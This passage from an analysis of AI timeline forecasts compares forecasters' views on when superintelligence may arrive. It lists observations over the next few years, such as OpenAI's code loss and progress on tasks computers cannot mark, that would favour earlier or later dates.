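Legg's and Erdil's forecasts can both be reasonable, since matching a typical person is much easier than surpassing every expert. Kokotajlo and Erdil, however, disagree directly. Patel moved from Erdil's view towards Kokotajlo's during 2026, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

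Several observations over the next year or two would favour one side:

| Observation | Favours early dates | Favours later dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss on its sample of code | Reaches 0.70 in early 2027 | Takes until 2028 |
| Capability indices at OpenAI and Anthropic | Speed up a second time | Keep to their present pace or slow down |
| Work that no computer can mark | Improves nearly as fast as mathematics | Falls further behind |
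| Progress if spending falls | Continues with little change | Slows in proportion |

The dates in the first row come from extending the two trends that Cotra and Denain found. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. Loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later at the 2026 pace, or about a year and a half later at the earlier pace. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, so reaching that range would also test whether loss predicts anything people care about.

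AI's performance on work that computers cannot mark is probably the most informative observation, because Patel's forecast assumes that the gains in mathematics will spread to fields where success is harder to define. The other observations provide little evidence about whether they will. A small example is Epoch AI's trial of whether AI can do Epoch's own work, which no model had passed by November 2026. If models pass similar trials in many workplaces in 2027, a median forecast of 2040 will be difficult to defend. If they still fail in 2029, it will be difficult to defend Patel's date.
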